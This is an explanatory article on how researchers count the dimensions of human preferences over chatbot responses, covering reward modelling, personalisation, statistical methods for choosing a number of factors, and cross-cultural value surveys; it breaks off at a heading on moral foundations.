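# How many dimensions do human preferences over AI responses have?

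## What does it mean for preferences over AI responses to have dimensions?

Companies that build AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on human choices. A person reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one, and after many thousands of such choices the company adjusts the chatbot toward the kind of response people pick. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people choosing often disagree, for example about whether an answer should be short or thorough, or whether blunt advice is rude. Researchers try to describe what people want with a small number of axes, or dimensions, much as a map locates any place with latitude and longitude. Some take their axes from surveys of human values, such as traditional against secular values, and others from properties of the text, such as length or directness. The number of axes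 needed depends on whether they describe the responses, the average choice between them, or the differences between the people choosing.

### From one choice to a reward model

The basic data are preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from a course on RLHF, gives an example in which two chatbots were asked in February 2025 for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote neat rhymed couplets, while the other rhymed loosely and mentioned the fish's three-second memory. Developers use preferences for tasks like this, which have no right answer. Preferences are also useful because people can reliably judge which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one. Annotators could instead score each response out of five, but according to Lambert,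 almost every developer trains on the choices and keeps any scores only as extra information.

A reward model turns many preference pairs into a score for any response, including responses that nobody has compared. It is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and puts out one number, r(x, y). To train it, developers need a rule that links scores to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

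P(first preferred) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the first response a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Bradley and Terry published this rule in 1952, and *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) credits Zermelo with an independent version from 1929. Statisticians have since applied it to chess players, soft drinks and scientific journals.

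Training infers the scores from people's choices. For each preference pair, the computer calculates the probability that the current scores assign to the person's choice, then adjusts the network to raise these probabilities across the whole dataset. A pair changes the network a lot if the rejected response had a much higher score, but very little if the network already predicts the choice with confidence.

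The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves every prediction unchanged, so a reward has no natural zero. Cattelan observes that two judges can make identical choices even if one dislikes every item and the other likes them all. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the scores rank responses to that prompt but don't show whether any of them is good.

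### From one reward to a reward for each person

Developers usually pool everyone's preference pairs and discard the record of who chose what. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) compares this to inventing a single user whose preferences are the population's average. Suppose 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. A chatbot that always gives the majority's choice disappoints 49% of people every time. One that gives each response as often as people prefer it disappoints everyone about half the time.

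Pooling also discards how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, most obviously the identity of the person choosing. They prove that a pooled reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that favours responses with a high average chance of beating the alternatives. Their hypothetical example is a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The pooled model gives information about the grant a lower score, which benefits the majority slightly but deprives poorer applicants of something they badly need.

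The alternative is to give each user a separate reward without training a separate model for each. Barreto and colleagues proposed a way to do so in 2025, and two other groups arrived at the same form at about the same time, in *LoRe* (2025), and in the work of Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. A user u's reward is a weighted sum:

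r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y)

The K functions φ_1 to φ_K form the reward basis, which all users share. Each function scores one quality of a response; *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) offers conciseness and formality as examples. The numbers w_u1 to w_uK are the user weights, and they record how much this person cares about each quality. Putting the weighted sum into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance that user u prefers the first response:

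P(u prefers y1) = σ(w_u · [φ(x, y1) − φ(x, y2)])

Shenfeld and colleagues picture the data as a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. With 1,000 users and 10,000 pairs, the table has ten million cells. If five functions are enough, every cell can be calculated from 55,000 numbers: five weights per user and five score differences per pair. Adding a user requires only five more numbers. The table can be reduced this much only if K, the number of functions, is small, which Shenfeld and colleagues state as an assumption.

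The number of dimensions, K, does not determine what each dimension represents. If we replace "length" and "formality" with "length plus formality" and "length minus formality", and adjust everybody's weights to compensate, every prediction stays the same. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the data can identify the space that the functions span, but not the individual functions. For a related reason, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, warns against treating a component that predicts choices well as a stable value or a real social group.

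### What the word "dimensions" counts

People use "dimensions" for three different counts, and one dataset can give a different number for each.

One count is the number of ways in which candidate responses differ. Candidate responses are the ones a person sees and chooses between. Two goldfish poems differ in rhyme, length, vocabulary, humour and much else, and some of these differences may matter to nobody. This count limits what the other two can reveal. If every candidate response has the same length, people's choices can't show who likes long answers. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that people cannot pick a viewpoint that none of the candidates expresses.

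The number of dimensions can also mean the number of features that predict the average choice. Eldagla and colleagues split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, w_u = w̄ + δ_u. The shared part gives the population direction, which is the component of the fitted reward that all users have in common. This direction assigns each response a single score, so it is always one-dimensional in a narrow geometric sense. Researchers want to know how many separate qualities go into that score.

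The remaining count is the number of independent directions in which people's weights differ, that is, in which the deviations δ_u vary. If everyone cares about accuracy to the same degree, accuracy adds nothing to this count, even if it largely determines the average choice.

An example with two users shows how much the counts can differ. Suppose length, in hundreds of words, is the only quality that matters, and user A gives it a weight of +1 while user B gives it −1. If one response is 100 words longer than the other, A picks the longer one with probability 73% and B with probability 27%. If it is 300 words longer, the probabilities are 95% and 5%. The average is 50% in both cases. A reward model trained on their pooled choices therefore gives length a weight of 0, the average of their two weights, and predicts 50% for every pair that differs only in length, although each person's choice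 is easy to predict. Two people with no interest in length would produce the same pooled model, even though A and B differ along exactly one axis.

Even the count of one depends on which weights are allowed. Eldagla and colleagues let weights be positive or negative, so a single function serves both users. *LoRe* requires weights that are never negative and add up to 1, so A and B need two functions, one that rewards length and one that rewards brevity.

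A pooled model recovers the average weight in this symmetrical case, but it doesn't generally do so. If the weights are +3 and −1, their average is +1. For a response 100 words longer, the two probabilities are 95% and 27%, and their average of 61% corresponds to a pooled weight of about 0.45. The logistic curve flattens toward its ends, so A's strong preference raises the average probability by less than its size would suggest.

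With more qualities, the three counts separate further. Suppose that candidate responses vary in four ways:

| Quality | User A's weight | User B's weight | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Formality | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Length | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Number of adverbs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The responses differ in four ways, two qualities have a nonzero average weight, and the users differ along one axis. A and B disagree about both formality and length, but two points always lie on one line, so their whole difference is a single direction that combines the two qualities. A second axis appears only with a third person who breaks the pattern, such as one who shares A's taste for length and B's indifference to formality. People in a large population can also disagree about both qualities along one axis, if everyone's liking for formal responses is in fixed proportion to their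 liking for long ones.

In the simulations by Barreto and colleagues, the features that affect the average choice can be completely separate from those on which users differ. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, including its length and number of adverbs. Each simulated user either likes (+1) or dislikes (−1) each feature, which allows 8,192 different users. The probability that a user likes any given feature is p. At p = 1, everyone likes every feature, so all 13 affect the average choice and users do not differ. At p = 0.5, the expected weight on every feature is zero, and users differ along 13 axes.

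A count of dimensions taken on one kind of prompt may not hold for another. In the weighted sum, the features φ(x, y) depend on the prompt x, but the weights w_u do not. Suppose someone wants a two-line answer about a train time and a long one about a medical diagnosis. If the feature is length, this person's weight must be negative for the first prompt and positive for the second, and a single fixed weight averages out the two preferences, as pooling did with A and B. One fix is to let the weights change with the prompt. Another is to split length into two features, "length when the question is simple" and "length when it is serious", which keeps the weights fixed but adds one dimension. Lambert regards dependence on context and framing, along with drift over time, as a normal property of preferences.

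### Steerable alignment

Steerable alignment means building a model whose behaviour users or developers can set to fit the preferences of different people or groups. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines a steerable model as one that takes a prompt and an attribute, such as a value, a philosophical school or a culture, and produces a response that faithfully reflects the attribute. The paper extends this to trade-offs between objectives o_1 to o_n, where a user chooses weights and the model maximises w_1·o_1 + … + w_n·o_n, which has the same form as the personal reward above. It also records the objection to this weighted sum that many philosophers who believe in a plurality of values think some values cannot be traded off against each other.

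Wu and Bodhwani require a response to match the stated condition, not merely to change when the setting changes. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures a similar idea by treating the user's goal and the model's output as points in a space whose dimensions are text properties such as reading difficulty, formality and length. The distance between the points is the steering error. Part of this error is overshoot or undershoot in the direction the user asked for, and the rest is side effects, which are changes in properties the user wanted left alone.

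The number of axes along which people differ determines how many controls a steerable model needs and how many numbers a developer has to learn about each person to set them. If the model has too few controls, two people who differ only along a missing axis get the same response at every setting.

### PRISM and Chatbot Arena

Two datasets recur in research on these questions, and each suits a different count of dimensions. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recruited in late 2023. Each filled in a survey about their demographics, their values and the behaviour they wanted from a language model, and 1,396 of them then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The instructions asked for two conversations on any topic, two on something that reflected the participant's values, and two on a subject that divides people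 in their community or country. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, with two responses to rate at each turn. Researchers can convert the ratings into preference pairs, up to six from a set of four responses, and a pseudonymous identifier links each rating to the participant's survey.

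Kirk and colleagues told the models in PRISM to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not affect the ratings. PRISM is therefore poorly suited to studying disagreement about length. Its sample also skews white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena) is a public website where a visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so nobody can judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over three million. The site ranks models by applying the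 Bradley–Terry formula to models instead of responses. Each model gets one score, so the leaderboard places them all on a single line, however many qualities influenced the votes.

Arena has no 50-word limit on responses, which averaged 269 tokens (word fragments) in the January 2024 data, and its visitors choose their own prompts. It therefore offers far more material on what predicts the average choice, but much less on any one person. The early data hold fewer than three votes per user, while PRISM has about 19 rounds of rating per participant who held a conversation. Any statistical method for counting the axes along which people differ needs repeated choices by identifiable people. Both PRISM and Community Alignment, a later dataset from five countries, record these.

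## How is a number of dimensions counted?

### The rank of a table

Suppose each cell in the table of users and response pairs now holds the user's score for the first response minus their score for the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this difference is the log-odds that the user picks the first response. If the reward basis has K functions, every user's row is a sum of the same K rows, weighted by that user's weights. The rank of the table is the smallest K for which this works. If every user's row is a multiple of one row, the rank is 1.

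The rank of a table of preferences reflects both what people share and how they differ. Users A and B in the earlier example agreed about accuracy but not about formality or length. Neither of their rows is a multiple of the other, so the table has rank 2. Subtracting each column's average removes what they share and makes the two rows negatives of each other, so the rank falls to 1, which matches the single axis on which they disagree.

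Researchers see this table only through people's choices, which are noisy and fill only some of the cells. Shenfeld and colleagues record each choice as a 1 or a 0, extract the strongest patterns from the resulting table, and use them as a starting point for fitting the Bradley–Terry model. Random error gives almost any table of real data the highest rank its size allows, so a useful count has to ignore some directions.

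Singular value decomposition is the usual way to find the strongest patterns in a table. It writes the table as a sum of rank-1 tables, ordered by size, and the singular values are their sizes. If the average is first subtracted from each column, the square of each singular value is proportional to the variance that its rank-1 table accounts for.

### Principal components and factors

Principal component analysis (PCA) applies this decomposition to measurements such as survey answers. It finds the direction along which people's answers vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variance that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variance along each direction is called its eigenvalue. Researchers usually rescale every question to a variance of 1 first, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of questions.

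Suppose a survey has four questions about how formal an AI's answers should be, and people's answers to any two of them correlate at 0.92. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 3.76, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08. The singular values are proportional to the square roots of these, so their ratio is about 7:1:1:1. PCA needs all four components to reproduce people's answers exactly, although the first alone comes close.

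Factor analysis assumes that each answer is the sum of a part due to one or more unobserved causes, called factors, and a part unique to that question, which includes noise. Here one factor is enough. If it correlates at 0.96 with each question, it produces a correlation of 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.92 between any two questions. It also explains 92% of the variance in each question's answers, and the other 8% is unique to that question.

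The two methods diverge further when questions have less in common. If every pair of the four questions correlated at only 0.5, a single factor would still explain all the correlations, but the first principal component would hold just 62.5% of the variance and the other three 12.5% each. PCA summarises all the variance, while factor analysis models only the variance the questions share. For this reason, *Development and Validation of a Scale for Measuring Instructors' Attitudes* (2010) examined the eigenvalues of a "reduced" correlation matrix, which has each question's shared variance on the diagonal instead of its total variance. Van der Eijk and Rose (2015) note in *Risky Business* that applied researchers often confuse the two methods.

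### Rules for deciding where to stop

Both methods return a list of directions from strongest to weakest, and the researcher has to decide how many to keep. Kritchman and Nadler (2008) describe the task as distinguishing small eigenvalues that come from a signal from large ones that come from noise.

The simplest rule is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, often 80% or 90%. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020), a tutorial for psychologists, describes such cut-offs as often arbitrary. They favour components that explain a lot of variance, whether or not the same components would appear in a new sample.

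Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component should account for at least as much variance as a single question. In any finite sample, though, chance pushes some eigenvalues above 1 even when the questions are unrelated. The number of components kept also tends to grow with the number of questions. *Analysis of Risk Factors in Patients with Subclinical Atherosclerosis* gives a typical range of a quarter to a third of the number of variables. Slides from the Psychometric Society (2016) cite the psychologist Bill Revelle's view that there is no best rule for the number of factors, but that Kaiser's is the worst. According to van der Eijk and Rose, it is still the most common rule in applied work, partly because popular software such as SPSS uses it by default.

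Horn (1965), in *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis*, proposed comparing the eigenvalues of the real data with those of random data, a method called parallel analysis. A computer generates many tables of random numbers, each with as many people and questions as the real table, and calculates their eigenvalues. Researchers keep the first component if its eigenvalue is larger than the average (or the 95th percentile) of the first eigenvalues from the random tables. They then compare the second eigenvalue with the second random eigenvalues in the same way, and continue until a component fails the test.

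*Development of the awareness, skills, knowledge* tested an 84-question questionnaire on cultural competence with 204 people. Parallel analysis kept four factors, where Kaiser's rule would have kept at least ten. In random data of the same size, the first eigenvalue averaged 2.58 and the tenth 1.92. The fourth real eigenvalue, 2.91, was above its threshold of 2.35, but the fifth, 2.22, was just below its threshold of 2.27.

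A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and the researcher counts only the points before the bend where a steep drop turns into a gentle slope. Van der Eijk and Rose report that people often include the bend by mistake, and *Principal Component Analysis versus Factor Analysis* (2021) warns that some plots have no clear bend. The method tends to count a few dominant directions and leave out a longer tail of weaker ones. In *PREVis* (2024), a survey about how readable people find charts, the plot bent after one factor, while parallel analysis supported five.

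Effective rank avoids a cut-off by giving weak directions partial credit. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed it as a version of rank that need not be a whole number. It takes three steps:

p_i = s_i / (s_1 + … + s_n)

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_n ln p_n)

effective rank = e^H

The singular values s_i become shares p_i that add up to 1, and H is the entropy of those shares. The number of dimensions is e^H. If K singular values are equal and the rest are zero, this number is exactly K. For the four formality questions, H = 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94, so the number of dimensions is e^0.94, or about 2.6.

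Del Giudice applies the same formula to eigenvalues, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. Squaring makes strong directions look even stronger. *The Square-Root Scree Plot* (Del Giudice, 2022) criticizes ordinary scree plots for this distortion. Here, the first direction is seven times as large as the second in the original units but has 49 times the variance, or 0.49 / 0.52 = 94% of the total. The effective rank calculated from the eigenvalues is only 1.3, so two published figures are comparable only if both use the same kind of input.

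| Rule | Count for the four formality questions |
|---|---|
| Rank | 4 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 2.6 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 1.3 |
| 90% of the variance | 1 |
| 95% of the variance | 2 |
| 99% of the variance | 4 |
| Eigenvalues above 1 | 1 |
| Points before the bend in the scree plot | 1 |
| Parallel analysis | 1 |

The methods disagree more on real datasets. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) analysed measurements of computer code. Parallel analysis gave 21 factors, Kaiser's rule gave 5, and the scree plot gave from 2 to 7, although theory predicted 6.

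Effective rank can also show how much the labels in a list overlap. Eldagla and colleagues represented 11 named concepts, including helpfulness, safety and fluency, as directions inside a reward model. The effective rank of these directions was only 3.48, and those for "safety" and "values" were almost identical. This figure measures overlap between the labels as that model represents them, not the number of preferences people have.

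### Prediction and coverage

Researchers can also choose the number of dimensions that best predicts data the model has not seen. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) splits the filled cells of a table into five sets, hides one set at a time, predicts it from the others, and keeps the number of dimensions with the smallest total error. Predictions get worse when the model has too few dimensions to capture real patterns, or so many that it fits noise that does not recur in the hidden cells.

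The hidden answers must not influence their own predictions. *Double Cross Validation for the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models* (2019) criticises an older procedure that estimated the axes without a person's row, but then placed that person on the axes using the whole row, including the answer to be predicted. This makes extra dimensions look better than they are. The paper's method places the person using only their other answers.

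Even a correct test can give misleading results if the data are formatted inconsistently. Eldagla and colleagues found that the public code for *LoRe* formatted preferred responses as ordinary text and rejected ones as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks. The model could identify rejected responses by their brackets, so held-out accuracy was about 98%. All its reward functions converged on the one direction that detected this formatting, so a count of dimensions would have been close to 1. With the formatting corrected, accuracy fell to about 59%.

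An axis improves held-out accuracy only if it changes which response the model expects a person to pick. One that moves a predicted probability from 90% to 75% may describe a real difference between people, but it adds nothing to accuracy. The best K also depends on how much data there is. Using PRISM prompts and 40 choices per simulated user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little improvement beyond six functions, where their scree plot also bent. More choices per user could support more functions, because each extra function adds a weight to estimate for every person.

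Coverage is calculated from people's explanations instead of their choices. Researchers ask people why they preferred a response, sort the reasons into a list of categories, and report the share that fits. If 85 of 100 reasons fit a list of six categories, the list's coverage is 85%. Broader categories raise this figure, and a single category called "quality" might cover almost every reason. Coverage also doesn't test whether the categories are independent, because people may name accuracy and completeness separately even if the two always favour the same response.

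A list of dimensions can predict choices well without being complete. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), raters compared speech recordings overall and on five named dimensions. A model using the five ratings predicted the majority's overall choice 92% of the time, but *SpeechCritic* cautions that this does not show the list is complete. If a missing quality usually favours the same recording as the listed ones, leaving it out reduces accuracy only slightly.

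### Why the data do not name the axes

Write V for the reward basis, with one column per function, and w for a user's weights, so that Vw is the direction in which this user's reward increases. Now take any invertible K × K matrix R, replace V with VR and replace w with R⁻¹w. The product is unchanged:

(VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw

Every prediction therefore stays the same. Statisticians call such a change a rotation, although R may also stretch or skew the axes. Suppose the two columns of V measure length and formality, and a user's weights are 3 and 1. If we replace the second column with "length plus formality", weights of 2 and 1 give the same reward, since 2 × length + 1 × (length + formality) = 3 × length + formality. The weight on length falls by a third even though the user's preferences haven't changed.

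The same problem affects the sign of a single axis. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a model with one shared reward and a number for each rater, positive for those who follow the reward and negative for those who choose against it. Reversing the reward and all the raters' signs leaves the probability of every choice unchanged, so the choices can separate two opposed groups but cannot show which one follows the "true" reward.

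The number of dimensions is fixed even though the choice of axes is open, because rotating or stretching the axes doesn't change the rank. Stretching one column of V does change its singular values, however, and so can change its effective rank. Effective rank is therefore meaningful only for something that neither operation changes, such as the table of predicted reward differences.

Researchers choose particular axes by adding a convention. PCA requires the axes to be uncorrelated and ordered by variance, which usually determines them, except when eigenvalues are equal. In the formality survey, for example, the last three components could be any three perpendicular directions in the space they span. Varimax, a common alternative, rotates the axes until each question relates strongly to a few of them and hardly at all to the rest. *LoRe* instead forbids negative weights, which rules out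 most choices of R.

Researchers name the axes after making this choice, and the names depend on it. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 write a label for each axis, such as "Informal vs. Formal", based on the responses that scored highest and lowest on it. Eldagla and colleagues compared learned directions with concept directions, which they made from pairs of texts that a language model wrote to differ in one quality. When a different language model wrote the pairs for "repetition", the new direction pointed partly opposite to the first, with a cosine of −0.25 between them. A plausible name is weak evidence that an axis is real. Van der Eijk and Rose cite Budaev, who showed that factors extracted from random, unrelated variables were easy to interpret using the existing literature.

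### What pushes a count up or down

Noise usually raises effective rank, because random error weakens the correlations between questions and spreads the variance over more directions. A person adds noise by answering the same question differently on two occasions. Del Giudice measured the effect of noise using the scores of 617,180 Americans on a personality test covering 30 narrow traits. The effective dimensionality was 17.5 for the raw scores and about 10 after correction for measurement error. Parallel analysis of the same test suggested six components or eight factors.

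Too few raters can distort a count in either direction. In small samples, large eigenvalues come out too large and small ones too small, which lowers the effective rank. Kaiser's rule can instead overcount, because chance lifts more eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis raises its thresholds to allow for this, but may then miss a real but weak axis. In very large samples, the thresholds are so low that even trivial axes exceed them, and *Teaching Software Metrology* offers this as a reason for its count of 21.

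Raters also need to judge the same items. In the original PRISM data, different users rated different responses, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to simulate extra judgements. If only one person judges each item, a model in which everyone has identical preferences fits the choices perfectly. Researchers then have to rely on similarities between the texts of different responses to find differences between people.

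A narrow choice of items hides some dimensions and can merge others. Suppose six questions measure two traits, three questions each, and questions about the same trait correlate at 0.5. If the traits are unrelated, the two largest eigenvalues are both 2, and Kaiser's rule, which counts eigenvalues above 1, finds two dimensions. If the traits correlate at 0.8, the two largest eigenvalues become 3.2 and 0.8, and the rule finds only one. Zopluoglu and Davenport (2017), in *A Note on Using Eigenvalues in Dimensionality Assessment*, argue that eigenvalue methods in general may perform poorly when factors are strongly correlated. Similarly, if the formal AI responses in a dataset are nearly always the long ones, a preference for formality is hard to distinguish from a preference for length.

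Yes-or-no answers can make preferences appear to have more dimensions than they do. If we ask people who differ only in patience whether they would read an answer of 100, 300 or 1,000 words, their replies will be no-no-no, yes-no-no, yes-yes-no or yes-yes-yes. Patience alone explains all four patterns, but the table of replies, coded as 1s and 0s, has rank 3.

Answers on a five-point scale cause a milder form of the problem. Van der Eijk and Rose simulated 2,400 surveys in which one trait determined every answer apart from random error. In the worst condition, with ten questions and a skewed population, Kaiser's rule found more than one factor in 63% of surveys and parallel analysis did so in 43%. These figures fell to 33% and 16% with polychoric correlations, which estimate how the attitudes behind the answers would correlate on a continuous scale. With five questions, the error rates were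 6% or less in every population. Random error slightly reduced the risk of finding false factors, although it raises effective rank.

For yes-or-no data, *A systematic approach to identify and evaluate missing data patterns and mechanisms* (2020) cites a simulation by Finch in which parallel analysis was less effective than usual. One can instead model the probability of each answer directly. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* does this with a logistic curve that has a separate threshold for each question, so one dimension is enough to describe the patience example.

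## How many dimensions do surveys of human values find?

Social scientists have counted between one and 19 dimensions of human values, and most of these counts come from four research traditions. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz asks individuals what matters in their lives. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel compare the average answers of whole countries. Geert Hofstede also compared countries, using answers from employees of a single company. Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others study judgments of right and wrong in work known as moral foundations theory.

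### Schwartz's circle of values

An earlier survey by Milton Rokeach listed 36 values, and in 1973 he doubted that any smaller number of factors could replace them. Schwartz started instead from a theory that people everywhere have to meet their biological needs, coordinate with one another and keep their groups going. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, derived ten types of value from these three requirements. Conformity, for example, comes from the need to restrain impulses that would hurt other members of the group.

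Schwartz's original questionnaire lists 56 values and asks how important each one is as a guiding principle in the respondent's life. Answers run from 7 (of supreme importance) through 3 (important) and 0 (not important) to −1 (opposed to my values). Respondents first rate the values that matter most and least to them, which gives everyone similar reference points on the scale. *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values* (Schwartz, 1992) reported results from 20 countries, and by 1993 the data covered 25,863 people in 44 countries, mostly schoolteachers and university students. A later questionnaire describes people instead of naming values, and respondents rate how much each person is like them. For example, one item describes a woman who thinks it is important to care for nature.

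Schwartz then turns the ratings into a map with a method called multidimensional scaling. A computer calculates how closely people's ratings of each pair of values rise and fall together. It places each value as a point on a flat surface and moves the points until strongly correlated pairs lie close together and weakly or negatively correlated pairs lie far apart. No arrangement fits every pair exactly, so the computer looks for the closest fit. Researchers then check whether they can draw a boundary around each group of points that, according to the theory, express the same broader value.

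The regions form a rough circle. Stimulation lies next to self-direction, because people who want excitement also tend to want independence, while tradition lies on the far side. Schwartz explains the pattern by whether acting on one value conflicts with acting on another. Following inherited customs gets in the way of seeking novelty, whereas kindness to friends and conformity both involve behaving as one's close group approves. Two axes summarise the circle: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement (power and achievement) against self-transcendence (concern for others and for nature).

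Researchers choose how many values to divide the circle into. Schwartz compares the circle to a colour wheel, on which red shades into orange without a boundary, and in 1992 he called the division into ten values "arbitrary". *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same circle into 19.

| Number of values | How the circle divides | Where freedom of thought belongs |
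|---|---|---|
| 2 | Growth and self-protection | Growth |
| 4 | The four ends of the two axes | Openness to change |
| 10 | The original types | Self-direction |
| 19 | Six of the ten types subdivided, plus humility and face (protecting one's public image) | Self-direction in thought |

Dividing values more finely can reveal differences that broad categories hide. Schwartz and colleagues describe a study in Italy, Spain and Germany that split security into personal safety and the stability of society. Concern for society's stability strongly predicted a belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal safety didn't predict it at all.

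To test the 19 values, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 6,059 people in ten countries, with three statements for each value. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether data fit a structure specified in advance. The model fell short on one measure of fit until they dropped nine of the 57 statements. Their main map had 18 distinct regions, because humility and the wish not to upset others shared one. They started the mapping from the theoretical circle, which could have favoured the theory, but a different starting arrangement gave very similar results.

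Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) repeated the exercise with a revised questionnaire and 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The pooled map reproduced the predicted order of all 19 values, but achievement and the two kinds of power (over people and over resources) were clearly distinct in only about half of the groups, and the model fitted worse in less developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest matter less where survival is less secure. If so, the same questionnaire can support different numbers of distinct values in different populations.

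### The Inglehart–Welzel axes

The World Values Survey asks representative samples of national populations hundreds of questions about religion, politics, family and other subjects. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), Inglehart and Welzel averaged the answers to ten of these questions within each country and applied factor analysis to the averages. They used more than 200 surveys from 78 societies and found two factors. The loadings below are correlations between the country averages and each factor.

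| Answer | Axis and end | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| God is very important in my life | Traditional | 0.91 |
| Children should learn obedience and faith more than independence and determination | Traditional | 0.88 |
| Abortion is never justifiable | Traditional | 0.82 |
| I have a strong sense of national pride | Traditional | 0.81 |
| There should be more respect for authority | Traditional | 0.73 |
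| Economic and physical security come before self-expression | Survival | 0.87 |
| I am not very happy | Survival | 0.81 |
| Homosexuality is never justifiable | Survival | 0.77 |
| I have not signed a petition and would not | Survival | 0.74 |
| You have to be very careful about trusting people | Survival | 0.46 |

The opposite answers mark the secular-rational end of the first axis and the self-expression end of the second. The first axis explains 46% of the variation between countries in these ten items, and the second explains 25%, for a total of 71%. The fit varies by question. Based on the squared loadings, the first axis explains 83% of the variation between countries in the importance of God, but the second explains only 21% of the variation in trust.

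These percentages describe country averages. The two axes explain much less of the variation among individuals, because differences between people in the same country can cancel out in the country's average.

The choice of questions also makes a count of two more likely. Inglehart had already found these two dimensions in data from 43 societies. Inglehart and Welzel then selected questions that measured them and had been asked in the same format in all four rounds of the survey. *Exploring the Unknown* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2005) reports that the two dimensions accounted for "over half" of the differences between countries in the earlier analysis, which covered more than 20 variables. So the share rose to 71% partly because they kept the questions that fitted best.

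Countries' scores on the two axes are stable over time. In Inglehart and Welzel's *Changing Mass Priorities* (2010), they correlate at 0.92 and 0.95 from one round of surveys to the next. Adding 23 more countries to the analysis produced the same two dimensions. Inglehart and Welzel could closely predict a country's scores from its income, its mix of industries, its years under communism and its cultural region.

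Stable axes may not be the only possible ones. Rich countries tend to score high on both axes, so a single dimension from poor to rich captures much of the difference between countries. Inglehart reported in 2018 that a single factor accounted for 81% of the variation between countries in the most important measures. A broader analysis of values surveys from 109 countries instead produced nine factors, which the researcher compressed into three: secularism, openness and support for institutions.

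### Hofstede's dimensions and Minkov's revision

Hofstede also worked with country averages, but from questionnaires that IBM gave its employees around 1970. With the employer held constant, Hofstede reasoned, differences between national offices should mostly reflect national culture. The result, published in 1980, was four dimensions:

- **Power distance:** how far people accept unequal power.
- **Individualism:** whether people put themselves or their group first.
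- **Masculinity:** whether a culture prizes competition and success over care and modesty.
- **Uncertainty avoidance:** how uncomfortable people are with ambiguity.

Hofstede's factor analysis gave only three factors. Individualism and low power distance fell on the same factor, and Hofstede separated them on conceptual grounds.

Hofstede later added two dimensions based on other surveys. Western researchers had written the earlier questionnaires, so Michael Bond surveyed students with one that drew on Chinese ideas of what matters. Hofstede adopted a dimension from the results as long-term orientation, which contrasts thrift and perseverance with attachment to the past and present. In 2010, he added indulgence versus restraint, based on Michael Minkov's analysis of the World Values Survey.

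In 2018, Minkov used new data from 56 countries to argue that Hofstede's list of cultural dimensions should be reduced to two. The first is individualism against collectivism, which includes power distance. The second, flexibility against monumentalism, resembles long-term orientation and contrasts an adaptable view of oneself with a proud and fixed one. The questions meant to measure masculinity and uncertainty avoidance did not form coherent dimensions.

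Different questionnaires can measure the same dimension under different names. Inglehart and Oyserman (2004) argue that individualism–collectivism and survival versus self-expression measure the same difference between countries, and they connect both to Schwartz's contrast between autonomy and embeddedness in a group. Adding up the dimensions from different surveys may therefore count some of them more than once.

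### Five or six moral foundations

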